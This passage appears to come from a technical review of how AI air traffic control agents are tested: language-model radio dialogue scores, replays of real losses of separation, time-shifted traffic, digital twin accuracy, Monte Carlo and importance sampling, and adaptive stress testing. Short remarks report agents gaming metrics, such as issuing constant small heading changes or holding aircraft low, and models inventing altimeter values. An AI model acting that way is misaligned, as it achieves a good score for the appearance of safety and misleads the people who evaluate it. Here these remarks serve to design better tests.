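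Their main automatic score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a reply contains the same words as the real one in the same order. These are the averages over the nine models when they had the example flight:

| Prompt | Own history | True history |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller's role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2. Adds local airspace | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| 3. Adds priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
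| 4. Adds strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5. Adds scripted responses | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The history made no difference with the lightest prompt, but with the heaviest, scores fell within the first ten turns and did not recover unless the model saw the true history, which helped all nine models. Ghazanfari and colleagues explain this as a loop in which a model answers "Roger" where the pilot needed an instruction, and that reply, now in its history, makes another "Roger" more likely.

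The prompt is probably part of the cause. It lists pilot transmissions to which the response must be "Roger", including the readback "at or below 1400". In the recording, the controller answered that readback by ending radar service and sending the Cessna to Hayward Tower. Ghazanfari and colleagues give this same handover as an example of a reply lost to the loop.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to keep information about a test flight out of the prompts. A pilot reviewed the models' mistakes under the first three prompts, and the researchers turned those mistakes into rules for the last two. The fourth prompt contains the Cessna's callsign and route, and the fifth contains near copies of some of the controller's clearances. Both prompts did worse despite this unfair advantage.

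Because several replies may be acceptable, the researchers also used another language model, GPT-5.5, as a judge. They gave it the real controller's reply and had it score the tested model's reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. To save money, they scored only the 25 replies most similar to the controller's in each combination of model, prompt, example and history, 4,500 in all, so the results make the models look better than they are. Even so, the average score for operational correctness was only 2.1, compared with about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 on correctness.

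One human expert then marked 180 of the same replies. The expert's overall marks correlated with the judge's (rank correlation 0.67) but were 0.79 higher on average, and 1.44 higher on the replies the judge had rated worst. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider it safer for a judge to be too harsh than too lenient. The judge may also have marked down acceptable replies because they differed from the one it had been shown. The expert could see the judge's marks while giving their own, which probably increased their agreement.

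The ROUGE-L scores put the nine models in almost the same order as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For individual replies, the correlation was only about 0.5. Similarity to a recording may therefore be good enough for choosing between agents but a poor guide to whether any one clearance is right.

The models lost some marks for correctness because the real controller gave information that wasn't available to them, such as the Oakland altimeter setting and a warning about a helicopter at 600 feet. When the history given to the models showed the controller volunteering such details, the models added some too, but made up the values.

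This test covered radio dialogue but not whether the models could keep aircraft separated. It involved one light aircraft, flying visually and talking mostly to tower and approach controllers. The models had no radar picture and no other traffic to manage. A perfect score would have shown that a model could say what the controllers said on this flight, but not that it could run an en route sector.

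### Why recordings contain so few conflicts

An agent that controls a sector most needs testing on conflicts, but recordings contain hardly any because controllers saw them coming and issued clearances to remove them. Julião (2022), a Delft thesis, treats this as a bias that controllers' separation actions leave in recorded data. An open-loop replay of a normal day would show no loss of separation even if the agent did nothing.

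The same bias spoils tests of alerting software, which only has to warn of conflicts. Suppose a program correctly predicts that BAW123 and AEU666 will lose separation in four minutes, but the controller also notices and stops the climb. The recording then contains no conflict, so a simple count would treat the warning as a false alert. Paglione's team discards alerts that disappear because of a clearance, which avoids counting correct warnings as false but also leaves them out of the count of correct alerts.

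Researchers can put conflicts back into the test by replaying the rare occasions when controllers lost separation, or by altering normal recordings so that aircraft come too close to each other.

### Replaying real losses of separation

NASA used the first method on the Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), a program that looks for losses of separation within about the next two minutes and works out a simple manoeuvre to prevent each one. Paielli tested its vertical manoeuvres on 100 randomly selected operational errors, which are losses of separation officially attributed to controllers. The test replayed the radar tracks until TSAFE acted. A simulator then flew both aircraft, normally allowing ten seconds for a pilot to react before climbing or descending at a typical rate for the aircraft type.

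Both aircraft had to stop following their recorded paths, even if TSAFE gave an instruction to only one. In one case, an aircraft was climbing to 26,000 feet, where another was already level. TSAFE stopped the climb at 25,000 feet, 72 seconds before separation would have been lost. But in the recording, 12 seconds before separation was lost, the controller told the level aircraft to descend quickly to 25,000 feet. If that aircraft had kept following its recorded path, it would have descended to the altitude TSAFE had given the other one.

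TSAFE prevented 18 of the 100 losses just by refusing altitude entries that would cause a conflict. Adding temporary level-offs during a climb or descent brought the total to 53, and allowing wider changes of level brought it to 72. Prompting the controller to confirm a level with the pilot, when overshooting it would immediately cause a loss of separation, brought it to 84. Paielli then corrected some of the recorded clearances to match what the pilot intended, and the total rose to 94. Those last ten came from better data alone, which gives some idea of how many losses TSAFE can fail to prevent when typed clearances differ from spoken ones.

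Some of the 84 depend on controllers changing their habits. In one nearly head-on case, a controller cleared an aircraft at 36,000 feet to descend through the level of another at 35,000 feet, and typed the new level a few seconds after saying it. TSAFE rejected the entry, so the simulated aircraft stayed at 36,000 feet, but the real pilot had already heard the clearance. Paielli proposes that controllers type a clearance first and speak it only after TSAFE has checked it, but the replay can't show whether they would do so when busy.

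Paielli stresses that these cases were harder than routine conflicts. Twenty-nine of them happened above 29,000 feet when the vertical minimum there was still 2,000 feet. The archive is limited in a different way as a test of an agent, because the mistakes in it were made by human controllers. An agent could recover from all 100 and still make mistakes that no human would make.

An archive of conflicts also can't measure false alerts, since a program that alerted continuously would catch every conflict in it. Measuring false alerts requires ordinary traffic. Paielli reports that in earlier work with Erzberger and others, TSAFE gave timely warnings more consistently than Conflict Alert, the system then used in the United States, and produced substantially fewer false alerts, but he does not give the figures.

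In *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace*, Tang, Robinson and Denery tested conflict detection in the crowded airspace around airports, using 70 operational errors from Dallas/Fort Worth and recorded arrivals and departures. A new method, which predicted turns from the aircraft's expected route instead of extending its path in a straight line, produced two false alerts an hour and an average warning of 38 seconds. If a pilot takes ten seconds to react, as Paielli assumed, that leaves 28 seconds for the controller to notice the alert, decide and speak, and for the aircraft to move out of the way. An agent that acted on its own predictions would save some of that time, but its false alerts would lead to unnecessary clearances.

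### Moving flights in time

The FAA used the second method to test conflict probes, programs that warn controllers of conflicts further ahead, up to 20 minutes in some cases. *Generation of Realistic Air Traffic Scenarios Using a Genetic Algorithm*, by Oaks and Paglione, describes how the researchers keep each flight's recorded path and profile but shift all its times by the same amount. If AEU666 crossed BAW123's route six minutes after BAW123 had gone by, moving AEU666 six minutes earlier brings both aircraft to the crossing point at the same time.

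The simplest ways to choose the time shifts are to squeeze all the flights into a shorter period or to pick the shifts at random, but neither controls what kinds of conflicts result. Paglione and colleagues note that two cruising aircraft on a head-on collision course are easy to detect, while a climbing and a descending aircraft that follow nearly the same track and come only slightly closer than the minimum separation are difficult. A tester could therefore make the same probe look good or bad by changing the mix of conflicts. To control the mix, the FAA team used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of time shifts, keeps and recombines the better ones, and makes random changes. A set is better if its conflicts more closely match a chosen distribution of crossing angles, closest distances, and climbs and descents.

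A missed alert is a conflict that the probe did not predict, or predicted with less than the minimum warning, which is one to five minutes depending on the probe. The team excuses a late alert when the probe could not have predicted the conflict sooner, for instance because a controller's clearance created it within that time. A false alert is a warning of a conflict that doesn't happen.

In one of their examples, an aircraft descended from 35,000 feet to 31,000 across the path of another at 31,000. The probe warned of a conflict at 14:10:25 and withdrew the warning four seconds later. It warned again at 14:11:58 and withdrew that warning after two and a half minutes. The team discarded a third warning, which lasted three seconds, because a clearance had ended it. The fourth came at 14:25:05, as the controller cleared the descent, and was still active when the aircraft lost separation 2 minutes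 and 5 seconds later. It counted as valid even though it gave less than the required five minutes' warning. One conflict therefore produced two false alerts and one valid one. The conflict lasted about 30 seconds, and the aircraft stayed at least 1,050 feet apart vertically throughout. This counted as a conflict because the vertical minimum at that height was then 2,000 feet, but it would not count under today's 1,000-foot minimum.

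For a larger test, Paglione and colleagues used two hours of traffic from the Indianapolis control centre, recorded on 26 May 1999. After time-shifting, the traffic contained 211 conflicts and 1,715 encounters, in which aircraft approached each other without infringing the minima. They ran a laboratory probe on this traffic twice, the second time with 60 knots of error in the wind forecast. An error of that size along an aircraft's track can make its predicted position wrong by 5 nautical miles after five minutes.

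| | Original forecast | 60 knots of wind error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts (of 211 conflicts) | 174 | 168 |
| Missed alerts | 37 (18%) | 43 (20%) |
| False alerts (against 1,715 encounters) | 449 (26%) | 522 (30%) |

Both runs used the same traffic, so the researchers could compare them conflict by conflict. With the wind error, the probe missed 12 conflicts it had previously caught and caught 6 it had previously missed. If the two runs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The test therefore did not establish a difference, but 18 changed results are too few to rule out a modest decline. The evidence on false alerts was much stronger, because the wind error added 167 and removed 94, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

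This method would suit an agent whose developers keep changing it. They could run each new version through the same few thousand situations and examine every one where the result changed, without having to agree on what a perfect controller would have done. The set would have to be large to reveal changes in rare failures. The developers would also need fresh traffic from time to time, or they would end up adjusting the agent to suit the test.

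Shifting recorded flights in time makes the traffic less realistic. An aircraft may turn to avoid another that is now 40 miles away, and its flight still reflects the wind at the original hour. This is acceptable when testing an alerting program, which only has to predict where the aircraft will go. A test of an agent uses the shifted flights only for their starting positions, and a simulator must fly them from there. Testing an agent this way also loses the comparison with a human controller that made replay attractive, because no controller ever handled the shifted traffic. Researchers have to give a controller the same exercise to get that comparison.

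## How accurate must the simulator be, and how is that checked?

In a closed-loop test, a simulator has to calculate what happens after each of the agent's clearances. If it calculates badly, the test may pass an unsafe agent or fail a safe one. There is no agreed standard for how accurate it must be. At a minimum, simulated aircraft should come into conflict in the same situations as real ones, so their behaviour must vary as much as that of real aircraft, as well as being right on average. The Bluebird team has shown that its digital twin closely reproduces a training simulator, but has weaker evidence that it reproduces the behaviour of real aircraft.

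### How the twin moves an aircraft

The twin updates each aircraft every six seconds, to match the radar. When an aircraft passes from replay to a simulated sector, the twin calculates its path from the last recorded position. Pepper and colleagues list 11 types of clearance that an agent can give. Most are the headings, levels and speeds described earlier, but there are also separate clearances for descending now and for descending when ready to be level by a named point.

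That distinction is a common source of error in the data. Keane and colleagues explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the records sometimes store "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make the simulated aircraft descend at once. Checking the radio transmissions for so many flights would be impractical, so the team uses the radar data to measure how long each aircraft waited and relabels the clearance accordingly. This may also relabel some clearances to crews who were slow to respond, and an agent needs to be tested on slow responses.

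### The model of climb and descent

Level flight is the easier part. The twin gives each cruising aircraft a speed drawn at random from those that past flights of the same type flew. For climbs and descents it builds on the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), EUROCONTROL's widely used model of aircraft performance. Apart from a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates the rate of climb as

dh/dt = [(T − D) × V / (m × g)] × f

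Here T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is the aircraft's mass and g is gravitational acceleration. The factor f is the share of spare power that goes into climbing instead of accelerating. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the result is negative.

Small errors in thrust or drag matter because the climb rate depends on the difference between them. If thrust is 60 kilonewtons and drag is 40, a 5% error in thrust changes the difference by 3 kilonewtons out of 20, so the climb rate will be 15% wrong. With its standard settings, BADA also predicts the same climb for every aircraft of a given type, so a full Boeing 737-800 climbs in the same way as a half-empty one.

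Bluebird keeps the equation, which prevents physically impossible flights, but replaces some of BADA's fixed values with curves learned from radar data. Pepper and Thomas (2023) describe the method for climbs in *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*. For each radar return from a real climb, they solve the equation for the thrust that would have produced the observed climb rate if the aircraft had BADA's standard mass and speed. The result isn't the engines' true thrust, since a heavy aircraft will look like a standard one with weak engines, but it is good enough for reproducing the climb.

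Each flight now has a curve of thrust against height. Pepper and Thomas average the curves for each aircraft type, then use functional principal component analysis to find the main shapes in which individual flights differ from the average. The thrust at height h is then

T(h) = μ(h) + w₁φ₁(h) + w₂φ₂(h) + … + wₙφₙ(h)

where μ is the average curve, each φ is one of the shapes, and each weight w is the amount of that shape in a particular flight. Two to four shapes are usually enough, so a whole climb reduces to two to four numbers. Pepper and Thomas fit a multivariate normal distribution to these numbers, which describes their averages and how they vary across flights.

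To simulate a new climb, the program draws a set of weights at random, uses them to rebuild the thrust curve and puts the curve into BADA's equation. The twin draws the weights once, when the aircraft first appears, so an aircraft that starts climbing slowly doesn't switch to an average climb rate at the next radar update.

*Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2025) applies the method to descents. It models drag and airspeed together because a pilot can adjust either to make the descent steeper or shallower. Any draw whose curves go more than about 5% beyond the extremes in the training data is rejected, which typically removes about 7% of draws. The data for both models came from radar over England and Wales between July and September 2019. The descent model used 116,066 flights of 13 aircraft types.

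### Accuracy, fidelity and calibration

Keane and colleagues define accuracy as how closely the twin matches the recorded data, using a stated measure and an acceptable limit. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace. It depends on whether anything relevant is missing, whether there is enough detail, and whether the simulated aircraft do anything real aircraft couldn't. A twin that cannot put an aircraft into a holding pattern lacks fidelity, even if every position it calculates is accurate.

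Position errors are measured in three directions. Along-track error is how far the aircraft is ahead of or behind its predicted position, and often comes from a wrong speed. Cross-track error is how far it is to one side, perhaps because the flight plan was wrong. Vertical error is the difference in height. All three tend to grow with time, so an error figure means little without the period it covers. An aircraft that climbs 500 feet a minute more slowly than predicted is 50 feet too low after one radar update and 1,500 feet too low after three minutes. A typical climb lasts five to ten minutes, according to *A Probabilistic Model for Aircraft in Climb* (2022). Keane and colleagues therefore propose measuring errors over one radar update and from each clearance to the next, resetting the simulated aircraft to its recorded position at the start of each measurement.

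The twin's predicted ranges are calibrated if a range that should contain the aircraft 95% of the time does contain the real aircraft about 95% of the time. The range should also be as narrow as possible while still passing this test, because a very wide range would contain nearly every aircraft and be useless.

An example with invented figures shows why the range matters. Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 will be less than 5 miles apart in three minutes. BAW123 must climb from 30,000 to 33,000 feet by then, so it needs a climb rate of at least 1,000 feet a minute. Real aircraft of its type average 1,500 feet a minute, with a standard deviation of 300. About 5% will climb too slowly and lose separation.

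A simulator has the same average of 1,500 but a standard deviation of only 100, so its aircraft are too uniform, and fewer than one climb in a million is too slow. An agent could clear BAW123 straight up a thousand times in this simulator without a loss of separation, although with real aircraft about 48 of those clearances would have led to one. An agent trained in this simulator would learn that the clearance always works.

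A calibration check would reveal the fault, because fewer than half of the real aircraft would be inside the simulator's 95% range of about 1,300 to 1,700 feet a minute. Comparing the averages would not reveal it, because both are 1,500.

### The check against the training college

For NATS's practice and exam exercises, the twin replaces its own probabilistic model with a copy of the trajectory predictor from the training college's simulator. The copy has to match the original closely because the instructors designed each exercise around particular conflicts.

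Carvell and colleagues checked the twin against logs of trainees' exercises from 20 November 2024 to 20 June 2025. They gave it the same starting positions, wind and clearances, then compared its flights with the logged ones. Instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, half of each separation minimum, because smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts between aircraft.

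| Exam exercise | Simulations | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The third exercise had the lowest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so the averages alone would have been misleading. Carvell and colleagues had to examine those aircraft individually to confirm that they would not create an unintended conflict or remove an intended one. Errors within the limits could also do this. If two aircraft were each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by 5 miles, which is the full horizontal minimum. This should be rare, because the mean errors were about a tenth of the limit or less.

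The check left out background aircraft that never entered the training sector, simulations that did not finish, and aircraft that had received clearances the twin and agents don't use. Pepper and colleagues ran a similar check on the college's 31 practice exercises, using 32 trainee runs of each, and found average errors well below the same limits in every exercise.

These results are good for the exam exercises, but they compare one simulator with another. The college's simulated aircraft also don't have the unknown weights and airline habits that make real aircraft hard to predict.

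### The checks against real flights

Pepper and Thomas compared their model's climbs with flights they had kept out of the training data. For each of 26 aircraft types, they checked the average time taken to reach 25,000 and 32,500 feet, and the model's error was 26.7% lower than BADA's overall. But BADA was closer at 25,000 feet for the two most common types, the Boeing 737-800 and the Airbus A320. Its errors were about 1.5 seconds, while the new model's were about 8 seconds for the 737-800 and 5 for the A320. At 32,500 feet the new model was closer for both.

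They also tested calibration. Ranges meant to contain 95% of the flights contained 97.2% on average, so they were slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. The version they tested corrected only thrust, whereas the twin now also corrects airspeed in climbs. Keane and colleagues plan to check calibration on descents too, but give no result.

BADA predicts descents poorly. In the tests by Hodgkin and colleagues, its estimate of the average time to reach the bottom of the descent was off by an average of 166 seconds across the 13 aircraft types. The simplest of their three new models, which uses a single normal distribution for the weights, reduced this error to 18 seconds.

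They also compared the spread of descent times. For the 737-800, the simplest model, a single normal distribution, had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158 from the real flights. This means that the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed from the real share by up to 15.8 percentage points. A mixture of 16 normal distributions roughly halved the distance, to 0.086, and a neural-network method reduced it to 0.077. The twin seems to use the simplest model, although the other two matched the real spread more closely. Pepper and colleagues describe the twin as using mixtures, but Keane and colleagues say it uses a single normal distribution, and both papers report accuracy figures for the single distribution.

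The twin's predictions for individual aircraft are much less accurate than its averages. Pepper and colleagues used the twin's average curves to predict the descent of each 737-800 in a week of real traffic. The mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. The mean error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23. If an error of 566 feet a minute lasted for two minutes, the aircraft would be off its predicted height by more than the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum. For testing an agent, the twin doesn't have to predict each flight correctly, as long as its aircraft vary as real aircraft do. But an agent that plans with these predictions has to leave room for errors of this size.

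The test week began on 1 July 2019, within the three months that supplied the training data. The results therefore give little idea of how well the model would do in winter or with 2026 traffic.

The rarest flights are the hardest to check and the most important for safety. Hodgkin and colleagues noticed that several real 737-800s descended slowly at first and then at a more usual rate, a pattern their models did not reproduce. An agent tested only in the twin might never encounter an aircraft that stays high so long after starting its descent. Other patterns may be too rare to appear in the data. The researchers had the most data for the 737-800, with 41,011 descents, and kept a fifth of them for testing. By the rule of three, a kind of descent absent from those 8,200 flights could still happen as often as about once in every 2,700 descents.

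### The assurance case for the twin

Keane and colleagues have organised the evidence about the twin into an assurance case. Its top claim is that the twin, which covers UK en route airspace and the training exercises, is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Six statements of context define the terms in that claim. The most important one limits the intended uses to training and testing agents. The case includes no claim that the twin is safe for use in operations.

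Four strategies, or lines of argument, support the claim, and they follow the data through the twin:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The twin's replay matches the processed data.
3. The twin's predictions match the replay.
4. The connection to the agents preserves this accuracy, and people can measure and understand what the agents do.

The order helps researchers find the cause of an error. If BAW123 descends too early in a simulation, the record may contain a mislabelled clearance, the twin may have interpreted a correct one wrongly, or its model may have the wrong drag. Each strategy depends on the ones before it, since checking predictions against a replay shows little if the replay is wrong.

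The strategies contain 11 main claims, which divide into smaller ones. Keane and colleagues work through one claim, that the twin reproduces the range of behaviour of descending 737-800s. Their evidence is the statistical distance between simulated and real flights in airspeed, rate of descent and time to the bottom of the descent. They also record the assumption that airspeed is a relevant quantity, which they justify because the model learns airspeed directly and because airspeed indicates how far the aircraft will travel.

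Keane and colleagues set no threshold for how realistic the twin's spread of paths must be. BADA gives only one path, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for spread. Instead, they judge whether the distributions look similar and whether each version improves on the last. That is reasonable during development, but it means that no result would count as a failure. They do require the twin's single best prediction to beat BADA by a statistically significant margin. But BADA is nearly three minutes out on a typical descent, so a predictor could pass easily and still be too inaccurate for a safety test.

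A better threshold would be based on conflicts. Researchers could measure how often real aircraft would have lost separation in situations like that of BAW123 and AEU666, and require the simulator to produce nearly the same rate. The college instructors reasoned similarly when they chose limits that would leave the conflicts unchanged.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They call their assurance case a map of the evidence the team must produce and the thresholds it must meet. Pepper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the assurance case, describe the twin in their conclusion as "quantitatively assured", which goes further than the case supports. For operational use, Keane and colleagues would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin can fail, and measures of extreme errors as well as averages.

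### What the twin simplifies or leaves out

The twin models the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, from 19,500 feet upwards. It includes only a simplified version of the busier terminal airspace below, where aircraft climb out of and descend into the main London airports. It excludes military and police aircraft except where they affect civil traffic. Researchers have to set up emergencies by hand, such as a radio failure or a cabin decompression.

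The twin also does not support holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as flying at 220 knots from 12 miles before a point. It treats "220 knots or less" as exactly 220 knots, which makes the simulated aircraft more uniform than real ones. Hodgkin and colleagues fitted the descent model to aircraft descending without speed or level restrictions, so its accuracy figures do not cover many of the descents that controllers manage most closely.

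The most recent published accuracy results appear to be from January 2026. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, took weather and other context into account and improved on a model without them by 20% across six measures. That month, Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, presented a simpler model that imitates BADA and ran 6.7 times faster on average than a version of BADA written in Python. The Bluebird team hopes to use methods like this to adjust predictions to each aircraft as radar data arrive. If BAW123 climbed slowly for its first minute, the agent could then predict that it would keep climbing slowly, and stop its climb below AEU666 in time.

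## What can fast-time simulation of many traffic situations show?

Fast-time simulation can show how often an agent fails and in what traffic. The failure rate applies only to the situations that researchers chose to simulate, which are called a traffic ensemble. Even if the simulated aircraft flew exactly like real ones, researchers would still have to decide how many there are, where they come from and what goes wrong. The ensemble's realism usually limits the result more than computing power does.

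### Building a traffic ensemble

The simplest ensemble is a sample of recorded days, each run as a closed-loop test. The aircraft arrive in realistic combinations, but the number of recorded situations is limited. Ten years of records for one sector contain about 175,000 half-hours, many of them during quiet nights. Researchers can produce more situations by altering the recordings, as the FAA team did when it changed the timing of flights to create conflicts.

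An encounter model generates new situations that statistically resemble recorded ones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes models built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. Researchers find cases where two aircraft came near each other and extract their heights, speeds, turns and climb rates. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which record how each quantity depends on the others. One network supplies a starting state for both aircraft, and the other gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next, such as a level aircraft starting to descend.

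The dependencies matter because aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. A model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate many encounters that never happen. Controllers also make the paths of nearby aircraft depend on each other, for instance by keeping one aircraft level while another climbs. The models for controlled traffic therefore generate both paths together.

Bluebird's digital twin has a scenario generator that works from real sector data or simplified airspace. Its settings include traffic density, conflict geometry, weather and conditions at the sector boundary, according to Pepper and colleagues. Each scenario has a seed, a number that fixes all the random draws, so researchers can rerun the exact scenario in which an agent failed.

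The project has also tried using language models to write scenarios. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) converts a sector's routes into a graph with points 20 nautical miles apart. A jet moves one point per time step, and a turboprop moves one point every two steps. At a jet speed of 480 knots, a step is two and a half minutes, so a 12-step scenario lasts half an hour. Two aircraft interact if they reach the same point at the same time or swap points. The language model receives the graph and a written request, and returns a list of aircraft with entry times, routes and speeds.

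Gould and colleagues tested the models on ten made-up sectors. In some tasks, the models had to place up to 30 aircraft with no interactions. In another, they had to place ten aircraft so that an exact number of pairs, from one to five, interacted, and most models did little or no better than random placement. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on every task. Keane and colleagues, in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set a pass mark of 100% for such benchmarks. GPT-5 reached that mark once it received feedback on its mistakes.

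A perfect score means that the generated traffic matches the request, but real traffic may look quite different. Keane and colleagues propose comparing generated scenarios with held-out days of real traffic, and asking controllers to score the scenarios. Without that comparison, generated scenarios can still test an agent on situations that are rare in the records, but they can't show how often it would fail over London.

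### What to vary

The simulations need to cover a wide range of traffic densities, because the number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Going from ten aircraft to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

Bluebird's twin can also vary the aircraft's performance, the wind and the pilots' responses, so the same starting traffic can develop in many ways. For example, if BAW123's crew hear 33,000 feet instead of 31,000, the aircraft will climb through AEU666's level at 32,000 unless the agent detects the error in time.

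To simulate a lost radio, the program stops delivering clearances, and every aircraft continues on its last one. A tester can copy the simulation at any moment and simulate a lost radio in the copy while the original continues. Doing this every minute would check for ensured separation 30 times in a half-hour run. To simulate lost radar, the program keeps delivering clearances but stops updating the aircraft positions the agent receives. Pepper and colleagues say a comprehensive safety evaluation would include rare events such as radio failures and airspace incursions, which they leave to future work.

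Researchers should not draw all these variations independently. Suppose each of ten aircraft has a 5% chance of meeting a wind very different from the forecast. If the errors were independent, all ten would meet such a wind in about one run in 10 trillion. But if a badly forecast weather front causes the errors, this could happen in nearly 5% of runs. An ensemble with independent errors would hardly ever test the agent on a day when all its predictions were wrong.

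### What to measure

The twin automatically records fuel use and the number of losses of separation, missed coordinations and clearances. As in a live trial, a tester should record how severe each loss of separation was as well as how many there were.

Unresolved conflicts should be counted separately. When Mallard, the planning agent, finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure even if the aircraft stay separated.

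The efficiency measures show when an agent achieves safety in unacceptable ways. An agent could avoid most conflicts by never letting aircraft climb, but they would miss their exit levels and burn more fuel. Kent and colleagues warn that learned agents often make constant small changes to heading or speed. Such an agent might score well on added distance, but the number of clearances would show if it issued more instructions than anyone could say over the radio.

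An average failure rate can hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose an agent has 60 losses of separation in 100,000 simulated half-hours, spread evenly across them. A new version has only 50, but 45 of them occur in the 1,000 half-hours when a thunderstorm closes part of the sector. The overall failure rate has fallen by a sixth, but the rate in thunderstorms has risen 75-fold, from 0.06% to 4.5%. Researchers would see this only if they reported the results for each kind of traffic separately.

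### How many runs are enough?

Estimating a failure rate by running many random cases and counting the failures is called Monte Carlo simulation. If each run fails with a small probability p, then n independent runs will produce about np failures, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

To estimate an event's probability per run, p, with a 10% relative error, the number of runs, n, must be large enough that np is 100. If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes 10⁸ runs. Bluebird's digital twin takes 36 seconds a run, so 1,000 processors would need about six weeks. A simulator 20 times faster would need about two days.

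Both calculations leave out the time the agent takes to choose its clearances. Mallard needs several hour-long safety simulations for every plan, and each would take 72 seconds at the twin's usual speed for a sector. Unless Mallard's internal simulation is much faster than the twin, a test of it could run slower than real time. Kent and colleagues plan to collect figures on its computing performance.

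A large organisation could pay for six weeks on 1,000 processors, but it could not get more recorded traffic. To do 10⁸ runs with 175,000 recorded half-hours, researchers would have to use each half-hour about 570 times. The simulated pilots and aircraft would behave differently each time, but the arriving traffic would be the same, so a combination of arrivals that happens once in 50 years would probably never appear.

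The ensemble may also contain situations in the wrong proportions. Suppose all of an agent's failures happen in thunderstorms, which affect one in 1,000 simulated runs but one in 200 half-hours in the real sector. The true failure rate is then five times the measured one. Running another 10⁸ cases from the same ensemble would reduce the sampling error but leave this bias unchanged.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

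Monte Carlo simulation spends nearly all its runs on traffic that the agent handles easily. Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality, then correcting the result. Let f(x) be the real probability of situation x and q(x) the probability with which the simulator draws it. Let I(x) be 1 if the agent fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

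p = Σ f(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [f(x) / q(x)] × I(x).

The sums are equal because q(x) cancels. Researchers can therefore draw situations with the altered probabilities, as long as they count each failure as f(x)/q(x) failures instead of one.

In an invented example, the agent clears BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level. One aircraft in 1,000 climbs very slowly, and one crew in 100 responds very late. These events are independent, and when both happen, the aircraft lose separation one time in ten. Nothing else causes a failure, so the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

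The researchers now make half of the climbs slow and half of the crews late. Both conditions occur together in a quarter of the runs, and one run in 40 ends in a loss of separation. Each failure gets a weight of

(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00004.

On average, 4,000 runs would produce 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.00004 / 4,000 = 10⁻⁶. The relative error is again about 10%, but one processor could finish the runs in 40 hours.

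This works because the researchers knew what caused the failures. Suppose the agent also fails once in a million ordinary runs, those with a normal climb and a crew that responds promptly, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then nearly 2 × 10⁻⁶. Only 1,000 of the 4,000 runs are ordinary, so there is about a 99.9% chance that the unexpected failure appears in none of them. The researchers would then report about half the true rate and believe their estimate was within about 10% of it.

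Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the altered probabilities is difficult. The cross-entropy method chooses them in rounds, using each round's results to shift the next towards cases closer to failure. It can still miss a kind of failure unlike those it has already come close to.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing gives up on measuring the rate and searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a sequence of decisions. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in how a pilot flies. When the run ends, its score is

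score = Σ log p(disturbance) + R if the system failed, or − d if it did not.

R is a bonus for causing a failure, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. Subtracting d rewards near misses, which helps the search before it has found any failures. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run scores highest among those that end in failure.

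Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 lose separation if BAW123 climbs slowly, which has a probability of 0.05, and its crew respond late, which has a probability of 0.01. The logarithms of these two probabilities add up to −7.6. The aircraft also lose separation if BAW123's crew climb to the wrong level, which has a probability of 0.0001 and a logarithm of −9.2. The search would rank the slow climb and late response higher because together they are five times as likely as a climb to the wrong level.

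Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of disturbances and returns more often to beginnings that have scored well. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search can choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead of controlling every pilot and sensor directly. It also doesn't need access to the workings of the system under test, so researchers could use the same search on Hawk, Falcon and a learned agent.

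The share of searches that find a failure is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find disturbances that cause failures. The probability of the path it finds isn't a failure rate either, since there may be thousands of other paths to failure. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe from that starting point, or the search may have stopped too soon. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only within a mathematical model, and researchers usually have to simplify a large system to apply it.

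### How ACAS X was tested

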